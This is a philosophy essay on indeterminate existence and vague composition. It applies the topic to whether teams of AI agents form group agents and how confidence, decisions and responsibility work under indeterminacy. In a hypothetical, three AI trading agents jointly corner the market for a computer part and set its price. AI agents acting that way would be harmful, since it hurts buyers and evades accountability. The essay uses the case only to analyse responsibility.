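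We can find the faulty step by trying the precisifications one at a time. Barnes's bold precisification covers both *a* and *b*, so both "boldly exist". For the link to hold, something that boldly exists would have to be such that it is true that it doesn't boldly exist. The only candidate is *b*, but "*b* doesn't boldly exist" is false, even though it is true at the world with *a* alone that *b* doesn't exist in the ordinary sense. The cautious precisification covers only *a*, so it doesn't help either.

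The logical truth therefore holds on both precisifications, and Logical Determinism causes no trouble here. The link is the principle that fails. The sentence was open because it combined a thing from one candidate world with a truth from the other, and this combination disappears when a single precisification replaces every "there is" in it. Similarly, in the imagined situation where the only child's sister exists, it is false that she doesn't exist in that situation, but nobody concludes that an only child could not have had a sister.

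Castillo-Gamboa says that the attack on negative vagueness relies only on Logical Determinism, but it also needs the link, which an opponent can doubt much more easily. The link is natural for "bald", where a claim is open because some admissible meaning makes it true. In Barnes and Williams's theory, a claim is open because it is true at some candidate world, which need not have anything to do with the meanings of words. *Why the Vagueness Argument is Unsound* gives the example of a world without language, and so without sentences that could have several meanings, in which it is unsettled whether there are eight things or nine. The paper adds that worldly indeterminacy in the number of things doesn't require vague sentences even where there is a language, which counts against the reply that our own sentences about that world are vague.

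Barnes accepts several precisifications of "there is", and so has more reason than most to want some link. The link could be limited. "There are exactly three concrete things" is open and, as the link requires, true on the bold precisification. Barnes would need to make an exception only for sentences that compare one candidate world with the truths of another.

Someone who thinks the indeterminacy comes from language, as Båve's account allows, should probably keep the link and object to the second premise instead. That premise assumes that if a fusion exists on another precisification, the claim that it does not exist is already among the truths. But if "there is-7" a fusion, the claim that there is-7 no such thing is false, and so not among the truths. Either way, the argument seems to work only if "exists" is read one way in the second premise and another way in the third.

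### What the other replies cost

Someone could reject the first premise by denying that there are clear cases of indeterminate existence. On this view, whenever it is indeterminate whether some things compose anything, it is also indeterminate whether this is indeterminate. Castillo-Gamboa calls the view implausible and unmotivated. "Unmotivated" seems too strong, since the simplest way to avoid sharp boundaries around the indeterminate cases has this result. But if people can know only what is determinate, they could never know that the half-built chair, or any other particular example, is a borderline case.

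That would create two problems for van Inwagen. By his own standard for assertion, he could no longer say of any particular moment that it is indeterminate whether the blocks touch, and his case against the sensible theory begins with that assertion. He would also need more than three truth values. Barnes and Williams would have to give up S5, but they have already described the alternative. They could still say that there is determinately some moment at which the matter is indeterminate, although no particular moment is determinately such a moment. If they instead ban repeating "determinately", the argument can't be stated, because its first premise repeats the word. The milder view, that repetition is allowed but adds nothing, doesn't help, because it makes every borderline case a clear one.

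Castillo-Gamboa concedes that the argument fails if, as Carmichael holds, there are borderline fusions. Van Inwagen could accept borderline fusions only by adding to his ontology of simples and organisms, since there would be something on Cicero's bed that is not definitely either. He would also lose his argument from the blocks, which depends on there being no suitable borderline object. Barnes and Williams would lose much less. They could apply their theory to composition instead of existence, and say that it is metaphysically indeterminate whether the blocks compose the extra object.

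A determinate cut-off would also block the first premise, but anyone who proposes one has to explain why it isn't arbitrary. According to Castillo-Gamboa, Merricks does this by saying that things have a fusion when the fusion would have non-redundant causal powers. If van Inwagen accepted a determinate cut-off, he would have to say that Cicero's life ends at a determinate instant, and he would have no reason left to believe in indeterminate existence. Barnes and Williams already accept that there is an exact first moment at which the blocks have a fusion. They would have to add that some particular moment is determinately the first, which would remove this example of indeterminacy but leave others, such as the open future.

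Epistemicists already accept sharp cut-offs, and they may have another reply. Magidor argues in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness* that epistemicists who broadly follow Timothy Williamson should reject the rule that if "p" and "if p then q" are both definite, so is "q". Castillo-Gamboa assumes this rule throughout. Barnes and Williams can't use this reply, because the rule is part of their logic.

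Rejecting Logical Determinism would be the most drastic reply. It would mean that some admissible precisification of "there is" breaks a law of logic. Barnes and Williams would lose classical logic, one of the main attractions of their theory, and the two-world model suggests they don't need to give it up. On van Inwagen's view, quantifiers have no precisifications, so he can keep the principle but has to reject the link. He might also object to the phrase "the truths", since in his logic it is unclear whether a claim that is neither true nor false belongs among them.

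Rejecting the link is therefore the easiest reply for van Inwagen and for Barnes and Williams. Castillo-Gamboa observes that accepting vague existence looked attractive because it seemed to require no particular view of composition, and because people could give the same answer about social and abstract objects. But rejecting the link requires a particular view of indeterminacy, on which a sentence can be open even though no admissible meaning of its words makes it true. Philosophers who already believe that the world is unsettled can easily accept this, but it isn't available to those who think that existence is vague and that all vagueness is a choice between meanings.

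## Whether a group of AI agents could be indeterminate in existence

Most of the examples so far have been material objects, such as blocks, chairs and cats. Many philosophers also believe in group agents, such as companies, courts and states, which have and act on their own goals and beliefs, in addition to those of their members. AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, now often work in teams, and some teams are more tightly organised than others. If some teams are group agents and others are not, there are presumably cases in between. But it doesn't follow that anything's existence is indeterminate in those cases.

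### Two questions about a group

Suppose ten AI agents work on a project. We can ask whether they compose anything, that is, whether there is an eleventh thing that has the ten as parts. We can also ask whether that thing is an agent. Universalists think the ten agents compose something even if they have never exchanged a message, so for them only the second question can be open. If all ten agents run on one machine, much the same is true for anyone who accepts that computers exist. The machine definitely exists, and at most it is indefinite whether it is an agent.

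That would be a vague boundary, not indeterminate existence. The machine would definitely exist but be a borderline case of "is an agent", just as van Inwagen's Socrates definitely exists but is borderline wise. It could then be indeterminate whether there is a group agent, even though everything in the room definitely exists. Existence is in question only if no definitely existing thing is a borderline case of being the group agent.

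Ten AI agents working together may also not compose an eleventh thing. Ten people can surround a tree together although none of them surrounds it alone, and we needn't suppose that an eleventh thing surrounds it. Perhaps ten agents can pursue a goal together in the same way.

A company can run many agents from a single copy of a language model. If that copy is part of each agent, the agents overlap, and by the usual definition overlapping things can't compose anything. We can avoid this by treating each agent as a separate running process with its own instructions and working memory.

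### The conditions for group agency

The best-known account of group agents comes from a 2011 book by Christian List and Philip Pettit. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) builds on it to give three conditions that any agent must meet. An agent must have states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs; states that motivate it, which serve as its goals; and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

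Each condition has borderline cases. A team of AI agents might keep a shared file of findings. The file's contents work much like beliefs of the team if every agent reads it before acting, but not if no agent ever opens it. In a borderline case, the agents might often consult the file but also often ignore it. Similarly, a written plan could guide everything the agents do or only some of it.

The ability to act on goals is the condition that most obviously comes in degrees. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, explains that an agent must keep pursuing its goals through significant changes in circumstances, so a sunflower that turns with the sun is not an agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together, but nothing in how they are organised settles what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the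 child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for making new plans, so there is a fact about what it would do in many situations, although Pettit grants that this too is indeterminate in some ways. If the same strangers met on the beach every weekend, they might gradually settle on signals, then roles, and then a way of making decisions in an emergency. They would become a rescue club, but probably no single agreement would make them one.

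Pettit also requires the human members of a group agent to knowingly go along with their roles. Ants and bees can form group agents without doing so, because their contributions are more or less mechanical. Pettit is writing about groups of people, so we have to decide whether AI agents are more like the people or the insects. An AI agent that carries out instructions automatically seems closer to a bee, while one that can understand a task and decline it seems closer to an employee. Neither comparison rules out group agents made of AI agents.

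List argues that some group agents are real. Social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. If we can't explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has the property. Pedestrians on a street and workers on strike fail this test, because we can explain what they do in terms of individuals. The test also has borderline cases, since treating a group as an agent may improve an explanation only slightly.

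But List starts with a collective whose behaviour needs explaining and concludes that it is an agent. This takes the collective's existence for granted, so List and Pettit's conditions alone cannot show that a group's existence can be indeterminate.

### A team that forms to answer one question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a real team of AI agents that researches a user's question. A lead agent works out a strategy, divides the question into subtasks and creates subagents to carry them out. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the design, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) but usually reports back in only 1,000 to 2,000. The subagents work at the same time, each with its own working memory. Another agent adds the citations at the end.

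The lead agent also saves its plan in an external memory. Willison, a software developer who wrote about the system in June 2025, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the system cuts off some of the lead agent's text once it exceeds 200,000 tokens, and the plan has to be kept. The memory therefore serves to hold a single long investigation together. When the investigation ends, the user has an answer, and the subagents have finished the tasks the lead agent created them to do.

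Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with too many updates. Anthropic fixed coordination problems like these mainly by rewriting the agents' instructions. In 2025 it still considered these systems a poor fit for work where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

This team is more flexible than the rescuers on the beach, because it makes a new plan for each question. But we may be able to explain everything it does as the lead agent using the subagents, much as a researcher uses assistants. If so, List's argument gives us no reason to believe in a group agent as well.

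*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) calls this kind of organisation centralised. In a decentralised system, the agents interact as equals and the group's behaviour emerges from their exchanges. Hybrid systems combine central planning with local independence. A decentralised group may be a better candidate for group agency than a centralised one, even if its members are less closely connected, because we can't explain its behaviour by pointing to a leader.

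### From ten agents to one system

The series below is invented, although its third stage resembles Anthropic's system. The last column assumes, for the sake of argument, that agents compose something when they are well enough integrated.

| Stage | How the agents are connected | Is there a group agent? | Do they compose anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They work for different users and exchange nothing | No | No |
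| 2 | They can all read and add to one file, but each has its own task | No | Probably not |
| 3 | A lead agent divides one question among the others, and the team then disbands | Doubtful | Unsettled |
| 4 | The team keeps a shared memory, takes on new problems and replaces members that fail | Probably | Unsettled |
| 5 | Each agent sees everything the others see, and a joint procedure sets all their tasks | Yes | Yes |
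| 6 | They pass internal states directly to one another and have no separate memories or goals | There is one agent, but perhaps no longer a group | Yes |

Each stage can turn into the next by small steps. For example, the share of the common file that each agent reads before acting could rise from 0% to 100% in a thousand equal steps. No single step seems to be the one at which a group agent begins to exist, or the one at which an eleventh thing does.

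The number of agents may change twice. At the fifth stage there may be eleven, the ten members and the group. By the sixth, the members seem to have become components, like the modules of an ordinary program, so there may be only one agent. It could be indefinite when the eleventh agent appears and when the original ten stop being agents.

### What van Inwagen should say

According to van Inwagen's theory, which he developed for organisms, things compose a whole only if they make up a life. Programs don't meet his conditions for a life, because people have to power and repair the computers they run on, and one chip can run many agents at once. AI agents therefore determinately compose nothing at any stage of the series.

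On van Inwagen's view, the individual agents don't exist either, strictly speaking, if they are supposed to be composite. He can still say, speaking loosely, that it is indefinite whether a team is a group agent, but as with the half-built chair, this is not a case of indeterminate existence. He should say the same about a company, because its employees are alive but do not together constitute a further life.

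His theory would be harder to defend if AI systems turned out to think, because he holds that thinking requires a composite thinker. If a team of AI agents appeared to think, he would have to count its activity as a life, accept a composite thing that is not alive, or deny that the team thinks.

### Measuring integration

According to a theory of degrees, the group might exist to degree 0 at the first stage and to degree 1 at the fifth. Smith's fuzzy domain could represent this, but the theory would need a way to measure integration and a reason why existence should depend on it.

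Researchers have begun to develop ways to distinguish an integrated group from a loose collection of agents. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses information theory to look for synergy, which is roughly information that the members carry jointly but not separately. For instance, if two agents each write down a random 0 or 1, we can't tell from either digit alone whether the digits match, but we can from both together. According to the paper, more work is needed to establish when groups of language models develop synergy across different tasks and measures.

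Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, measure something closer to agency. They treat a group as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by regarding its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. To illustrate, they simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model that treats each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels. For comparison, they used a baseline that predicts no change.

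The results depended on the voting rule. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, voters pay for the effect of their votes on others, which encourages them to state their preferences honestly. Median voting adopts the middle proposal. Under random dictatorship, a citizen chosen by lot decides for everyone.

| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change | Improvement |
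|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

These figures could plausibly represent degrees of agency, but not degrees of existence. A country that picks its rulers by lot doesn't exist any less than other countries, and nothing could exist to a negative degree. Jørgensen and colleagues' account concerns only when it is useful to treat a group as an agent, so they don't suggest that the figures measure existence.

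A high score may not even show that there is an agent besides the members. Suppose the same citizen always decided for the whole country. The country would behave exactly like an agent with that citizen's preferences, so the model should predict it very well. But that citizen is the only agent we would need to mention. The same problem arises for a team of AI agents whose leader makes all the decisions.

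A single degree of existence would also have to combine several features of a team. One team may share all its information but disband after an hour, while another lasts for years but shares very little. There is no obvious way to weigh shared information against duration. More fundamentally, existence may not depend on integration at all. Many people find it natural to think that two blocks make up a new object when they are firmly joined, but it is much less natural to think that computers do so when they exchange more messages.

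### A condition for composition

Barnes and Williams's theory needs no measure to represent a group whose existence is unsettled. At the third stage, there could be one candidate world in which the ten agents compose an eleventh thing and another in which they compose nothing. But the theory doesn't include a condition for composition, so someone has to add one. Perhaps agents compose something if and only if they are organised well enough to pursue a goal together in a range of circumstances.

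Barnes's test requires us to show that the indefiniteness would remain if all our words were precise. "Well enough" and "a range of circumstances" are vague, but we could replace them with a rule that the agents must reach the goal in at least 800 of 1,000 listed situations. There would then be a definite answer to whether they satisfy the rule.

A believer in metaphysical indeterminacy can reply that the rule only addresses a different question. The original question was whether there is an eleventh thing, and we can ask that as a question about how many things there are, without using words such as "organised" or "group". This reply is fair and resembles the argument about the blocks, but it works only if organisation can bring a further thing into existence. A sceptic will say that organisation only changes what the ten agents do together.

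Perhaps the best reason to believe that a group exists in addition to its members is that a goal needs an owner. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a common design for learning systems in which one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions and the critic tries to make accurate ones, so neither aims at the reward itself. Yet the pair behaves as if it aimed at the reward. If something must own that goal, it seems to be the pair. But the actor and the critic could also own it jointly, as ten people can surround a tree, and then we need no third thing.

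### Groups that people create by deciding

Social groups could also be a source of indeterminacy in the world, because people's decisions help to make such groups what they are. *Three sources of social indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy is pervasive in social life, partly because the ideas that help create social phenomena are often disorganised. *Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) finds that the philosophy of social reality has neglected vagueness.

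*Social Construction and Indeterminacy* argues that vague judgements can produce metaphysical indeterminacy in Barnes and Williams's sense. For some social groups, people's judgements determine what membership consists in. The paper concludes that if it is unsettled whether somebody meets a vague condition set by these judgements, it is unsettled in the world whether that person is a member. The paper is about groups of people, but a company could create a team of AI agents in the same way, by ruling that it consists of all agents sufficiently involved in a project.

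The company's rule would produce borderline members, but the team would still definitely exist, like the loosening table. For the team's existence to be unsettled, the company would need a rule about when there is a team at all, such as that a team exists once enough agents have accepted the task. If four agents have accepted and it is unclear whether four are enough, it is unclear whether there is a team.

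This indeterminacy probably doesn't meet Barnes and Williams's definition, because it comes from a vague decision rather than from how the world is apart from what people think and say. A defender could answer that once people have created a social fact, it is as much a part of the world as any other. But it seems at least as natural to say that the company didn't make its rule precise enough, just as a semantic theorist would say that we haven't made the meaning of "bald" precise enough.

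### The case for vague words

The simplest view of the series is that the words "group" and "agent" are vague and nothing else is unsettled. Two engineers could agree about every message the ten agents exchange, everything they remember, and what they would do in any situation, and still disagree about whether the team is a group agent. But they would have nothing left to investigate. Their disagreement would be like one about whether Williams's blue-green chair is blue.

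This view is more convincing for AI agents than for the two blocks, where van Inwagen found no suitable borderline object. Anyone who believes in ordinary objects already accepts that a computer running all ten agents exists, and that computer can be the borderline agent. Even without such a computer, Carmichael could provide an object that definitely exists and is a borderline fusion.

The agents might run on computers in different countries, and it may be unsettled whether those computers compose anything. That uncertainty would be the same if the computers were running weather forecasts, so it has nothing to do with whether the agents form a group. The series therefore provides good examples of borderline agents but, so far, not of indeterminate existence.

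### Whether a conscious subject can be borderline

Consciousness might change this verdict, because whether anyone is having experiences seems to depend on more than how we use the word "agent". But consciousness also provides an objection to indeterminate group agents, since it seems that nothing could be a borderline case of a conscious subject. Either there is something it is like to be the group or there isn't, because even a partial experience would be an experience.

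In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues by elimination that there are borderline cases of consciousness. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates what is conscious from what isn't, or there are borderline cases. Schwitzgebel sets aside the first two options as highly counterintuitive and argues that a sharp line is implausible because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information among its processes.

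If consciousness began with a sudden large change, we would expect other sudden changes at the same point, as when water freezes. Researchers don't consistently find such a point when people wake up, as a fetus develops, or among animals of increasing complexity. The change could instead be very small, like the difference between having no money and having a penny. But then some creature should have only a speck of experience, which is unlikely because even ants and snails have rich senses.

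Schwitzgebel replies that people who find borderline consciousness inconceivable are trying to imagine what it would be like. They are bound to fail because, by definition, there is nothing it is determinately like. Rejecting borderline shades of green because none of them matches a sample of definite green would be the same mistake.

Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have argued more carefully that a concept is vague only if people who understand it can conceive of or describe its borderline cases. Schwitzgebel replies that our understanding of consciousness may be incomplete, as people's understanding of life was in 1500. This seems a good reply unless introspection reveals the essence of conscious states, as Philip Goff believes. Schwitzgebel notes that even if introspection does reveal their essence, it might not tell us about borderline cases.

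The defence doesn't establish indeterminate existence, however, because a borderline conscious snail still definitely exists. Schwitzgebel also intends the argument to work on most theories of vagueness, including supervaluationism, so it doesn't show that the indeterminacy comes from the world.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) come closer to the question of existence in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*. They use "conscious subject" for a bundle of experiences that somebody has together, rather than for the body or person that has them. They argue that the number of these subjects need not be a determinate whole number.

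One example from the literature is an AI system in orbit with 200 robots on the planet below, each with its own processor. If the parts are very closely connected, there is plausibly one subject with many bodies. If they are barely connected, there are plausibly 200 subjects, or 201 if the orbiting system is conscious too. If the degree of connection is somewhere in between, it may be indeterminate whether there is one subject or 201. If all the machines start out too simple to be conscious and gradually improve together, it may be indeterminate for a while whether there are any subjects.

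An earlier paper, *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, bases a similar case on Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. It suggests that when one part of such a system learns what another is thinking, this might be neither determinately introspection nor determinately communication. Such intermediate designs seem possible to build. Schwitzgebel observes in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that an AI system can make information available to some of its processes but not others.

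Some theories of consciousness don't allow such cases. Integrated information theory, which calculates consciousness from a system's structure, always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that its boundaries are implausibly sharp, since a tiny change in structure can greatly change that number.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson leave open two ways of understanding the middle cases. There might be an exact fraction of a subject, such as 0.3589, which would fit Smith's degrees of existence. Or it might be indeterminate whether there is one subject or none, which would fit Barnes and Williams's candidate worlds.

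Whether either would be indeterminate existence depends on what experiences are. If experiences are physical processes, then the processes in all 201 machines definitely exist, and the only things left indefinite are which processes count as experiences and which experiences belong together. The subjects would then be borderline in the same way as the computer that may or may not be an agent.

The alternative is that experience is something further that physical processes produce. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that if the unity of experience is fundamental and can be vague, there is vagueness at the fundamental level. Many philosophers reject fundamental vagueness, but Barnes has argued that any metaphysical indeterminacy must be partly fundamental. If experience is something further, no definitely existing process would be a borderline case of the subject, and it could be unsettled whether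 there is a subject at all. This is the most promising way for a group of AI agents to be indeterminate in existence. It requires that their combined activity could produce a subject distinct from all of them, and no accepted theory of consciousness yet settles whether it could.

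## Attributing goals to a group whose existence is indeterminate

Suppose three AI agents trade in a computer part. Agent A predicts shortages, B buys ahead of them, and C sells the stock to the highest bidder. Together they come to hold nearly the whole supply and can set the price. Call this outcome G. None of the three aims at G, but they share a memory and adjust to one another so closely that, if they make up a group agent, G is its goal. Suppose also that it is metaphysically indeterminate whether they make up a group agent, and that nothing that definitely exists, such as a shared computer, is a borderline case of a group agent.

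### What one can say about the goal

In Barnes and Williams's theory, A, B and C do exactly the same things in every candidate world. Suppose there are ten such worlds, which differ only in how much organisation it takes for agents to make up a further agent. In six of them A, B and C make up a group agent, and in four they don't. There are no other agents. In Smith's theory, the group might instead exist to degree 0.6. The two theories give these results:

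| Sentence | Six worlds with a group agent | Four worlds without one | Status | Smith's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a group agent that aims at G | true | false | indeterminate | 0.6 |
| If there is a group agent, it aims at G | true | true | determinately true | 1 or 0.6 |
| If there is a group agent, it aims to prevent G | false | true | indeterminate | 0.4 |
| A, B and C together bring about G | true | true | determinately true | 1 |
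| There are exactly three agents | false | true | indeterminate | 0.4 |
| There are exactly four agents | true | false | indeterminate | 0.6 |
| There are three agents or four | true | true | determinately true | 0.6 |
| There is a group agent that aims at G, and there are exactly three agents | false | false | determinately false | 0.4 |

"If there is a group agent, it aims at G" is true in all ten worlds. In the four without a group, it is trivially true, because classical logic counts a conditional as true when its if-clause is false. The conditional is still informative, because "if there is a group agent, it aims to prevent G" is false in the other six. We can therefore be sure which goal the group would have even if we are not sure that it exists.

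In Smith's theory, how true this conditional is depends on how we interpret it. If it means that every group agent aims at G, it is true to degree 1, because the partly existing group fully aims at G. If it means that either there is no group agent or there is one that aims at G, it is true to degree 0.6, the higher of its disjuncts' degrees (0.4 and 0.6). The two interpretations are equivalent here in classical logic, since there is at most one group.

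We can also get numbers from the candidate worlds by scoring each claim by the share of worlds in which it is true. "There are three agents or four" then gets 1 instead of 0.6, and the last sentence in the table gets 0 instead of 0.4. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, uses shares of precisifications in this way as degrees of determinacy, but leaves open how much weight each precisification should have.

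If existence is indeterminate only de dicto, nobody can properly say of this very group that it is a borderline case of existing and that it wants G. Suppose we introduce the name "Trio" for the group. The name refers to a fourth agent in six worlds and to nothing in four. So neither "Trio wants G" nor "Trio is something whose existence is unsettled" is determinately true.

A, B and C definitely exist, and statements about them can replace most of what people want to say about the group. We can say that it is indeterminate whether they make up a group agent, that if they do, it aims at G, and that together they bring about G. It is harder to say what has the goal. "They want G" is false if it means that each of them wants G. It may be true if it means that they want G jointly, but then the goal needs no further owner, as with the actor and the critic. Van Inwagen holds that many things can't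 think jointly, and someone who holds the same about wanting should say only that A, B and C behave as if they had a common goal.

### Ignorance and unsettledness

An engineer who says "I don't know whether there is a group agent here" may mean that there is an answer nobody has found yet. In that case, it makes sense to read the agents' logs, and to be perhaps 60% confident in the meantime that there is a group agent. If it is indeterminate whether the group agent exists, reading the logs won't settle the question, and it is unclear what the 60% would measure.

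Hartry Field argues in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* that science depends on the distinction between a fact nobody can verify and the absence of any fact. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it and Einstein thought there wasn't.

Field proposes that a rational person's degree of belief in a claim is the probability that the claim is determinately true:

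Q(p) = P(Dp)

Here Q gives the person's actual degrees of belief, D means "determinately", and P is an ordinary probability function that Field treats as a mere device for calculating Q. Field's main examples are vague words such as "rich", but the rule mentions only determinacy, so we can apply it to the group. Three observers might have these beliefs:

| Observer | Probability that there is determinately a group agent | Probability that there is determinately none | Probability that it is unsettled | Belief that there is one | Belief that there is none |
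|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that there is an answer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Unsure whether there is an answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sure that there is no answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two beliefs add up to 1 for the observer who is sure there is an answer, as in ordinary probability theory. They add up to less than 1 for the other two, and the shortfall is the probability that the matter is unsettled. All three fully believe that there either is or isn't a group agent, because that is determinately true. The observer who is sure there is no answer also fully believes that there are either three or four agents, but has no belief that there are three and none that there are four.

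Field accepts that there either is or isn't a group agent but denies that there must be a determinate fact about which, as Barnes and Williams do for Sparky. Concluding that there must be such a fact would require two conditionals: if there is a group agent, then determinately there is, and if there isn't, then determinately there isn't. On the ordinary logical reading of "if", an observer who is sure that the question has no determinate answer has degree of belief 0 that both conditionals are true.

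*Indeterminacy and Triviality* (Santorio and Williams 2022) raises a problem for theories of this type. By Field's rule, people believe a claim exactly as strongly as they believe that it is determinate, so anyone certain of a claim must also be certain that it is determinate. The paper proves that this requirement, together with a few minimal assumptions, has a very implausible consequence when someone is certain that a claim is indeterminate.

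Field's rule also fits badly with Barnes and Williams's theory. They hold that it is either true that there is a group agent or true that there isn't, so an observer who has no belief in either claim has no belief in a true one. In *Nonclassical minds*, Williams compares four attitudes to a claim one knows to be indeterminate: rejecting it, accepting it, believing it to the degree that it is determinate, and a state in which none of these is determinately correct. Field's rule amounts to rejecting the claim. The last attitude fits Barnes and Williams's theory better, since if it is indeterminate whether a claim is true, it should be indeterminate whether to believe it.

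Rejecting an indeterminate claim seems right in some cases, and being half confident in it seems right in others. If the future is open, it may be indeterminate whether a spinning coin will land heads, but people are about half confident that it will and would be foolish to reject the claim. Half confidence is less plausible when two neighbouring colour patches look exactly alike, because the claim that one is red and the other isn't seems absurd.

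In an earlier article, *Indeterminacy and Normative Silence* (2012), Williams tried to explain why people react so differently to different cases of indeterminacy. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the article also asks why philosophers can't agree on the proper reaction to borderline cases. Williams's explanation is that indeterminacy is "normatively silent", meaning roughly that the indeterminacy of a claim doesn't by itself require any particular attitude to it. Two investigators could then agree that it is unsettled whether A, B and C make up a group agent, yet one could reject the claim that they do and the other could half-believe it, without either misunderstanding indeterminacy.

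Eklund objects that the view is either less new than it looks or poorly supported. If Williams means that different kinds of indeterminacy call for different attitudes, the view is hard to distinguish from the traditional one Williams rejects, on which "indeterminacy" labels several phenomena. If Williams means that a single phenomenon leaves our attitudes open, the view is radical, but the arguments don't adequately support it. On the traditional view, we would still need to find out whether the group's indeterminacy is more like that of a spinning coin or that of a borderline colour.

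### Whom to hold to account

Suppose a regulator has to record who is responsible for cornering the market. It can charge the group as a single agent, charge A, B and C separately, or divide the responsibility between the group and its members. These measures may affect the market differently, but the effects of each are the same whether or not there is a group, because A, B and C behave the same way in all ten worlds. The following illustrative figures therefore measure only how just each outcome would be:

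| Whom to charge | If there is a group agent | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The group | 100 | 0 |
| The members only | 20 | 80 |
| Both, in part | 75 | 60 |

If the regulator is merely ignorant, and 60% confident that there is a group agent, it should weight the figures by its confidence. Charging the group is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. Charging only the members is worth 44, and dividing the responsibility is worth 69, so the regulator should hedge by dividing the responsibility.

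In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) develops a model that rules out hedging when the matter is unsettled. Its first rule, Caprice, permits an option if and only if it is best on at least one precisification. The regulator may therefore charge either the group or its members, but may not divide the responsibility, because that isn't best in any of the ten worlds. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, which is to choose at random, with chances that match the shares of precisifications. Isaac Levi, writing on decisions under uncertainty, starts from a similar list of admissible options but selects the one with the best worst case.

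| Rule | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|
| Weight by 60% confidence | Divide the responsibility |
| Weight by a degree of truth of 0.6 | Divide the responsibility |
| Caprice | Charge either the group or the members |
| Randomize | Charge the group with a chance of 60%, the members with a chance of 40% |
| Levi's rule | Charge the members only |

Field's degrees of belief don't lead to a choice when the regulator is certain that there is no answer, because both columns then have a weight of 0 and every option is worth 0.

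These differences matter for the old worry that an unsettled world is hard to tell apart from an unknowable one. If Williams's rules are right, a compromise is reasonable only if the world is unknowable. *Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams 2011) also argues that classical theories of indeterminacy have distinctive practical consequences. But in the 2014 article, Williams looks for rules that would make a certain pattern of choices rational and doesn't claim to prove that the pattern is right, so an opponent who sees no difference between the two readings can reject the rules.

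Choosing at random can go badly wrong when one decision follows another. Suppose the regulator charges the group on Monday and clears the members. On Tuesday it has to decide whether to enforce the charge, but it acts as if there were no group and closes the case. If it chooses afresh each day, the chance that nobody is held responsible for G is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, although this outcome isn't best in any candidate world. Under Williams's remedy, once the regulator has charged the group, it rules out the four worlds without a group and bases later decisions on the remaining six.

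The regulator could be keeping the running score only as a record, or it could really have made up its mind that there is a group. Williams is attracted to the idea that people make up their minds in such cases, and thinks it handles indeterminacy in law well. The decision would be arbitrary, but anyone who called it irrational would be relying on a precisification no better than the regulator's.

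Adam Elga raised a difficulty about waiting. Suppose the regulator can postpone its decision and gain a small benefit worth 1, but knows that it will later choose at random, with a 0.6 chance of charging the group and a 0.4 chance of charging the members. If there is a group, waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 + 1 = 69, which is less than the 100 from charging the group now. If there isn't, waiting is worth 33, which is less than the 80 from charging the members now. So waiting seems forbidden, although it brings a benefit and closes off no option.

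Williams agrees that waiting should be allowed. One reply is that we should assess waiting on each precisification by assuming that the regulator will later act rationally, and so will do what is best on that precisification. Waiting is then worth 101 if there is a group and 81 if there isn't, which makes it the best option in both cases.

The reply doesn't help with a lottery. If the regulator draws lots now, with a 60% chance of charging the group, no later decision remains, so the lottery is worth 68 if there is a group and 32 if there isn't. A bonus of 1 would not make the lottery permissible. Under Williams's rules, the regulator therefore may not hold the lottery but must choose at random with the same chances. Williams finds this puzzling but sees no argument that it is wrong. This result seems a serious drawback for a public body, which should treat like cases alike and give reasons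 for what it does. If the regulator kept one running score for all its cases, later teams organised in the same way would get the same treatment, but the first decision would still be arbitrary.

There is no agreed rule for choosing among options that are only indeterminately permissible. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two existing rules and proposes two others. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, surveys three broad approaches to moral decisions of this kind and says it is too early to tell which will succeed.

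### Alpha and Omega

The closest worked-out precedent concerns people who may or may not survive. Williams returns to van Inwagen's Cabinet, where Alpha is the person who goes in and Omega is the person who comes out. Before going in, Alpha, who is entirely selfish, can either invest $100 with a broker, which will earn Omega thousands, or spend it on a last party.

Williams gives Alpha's life up to the Cabinet a value of −100, any further years +100, the riches +100 and the party +10. The total values for Alpha are:

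| Choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha isn't Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

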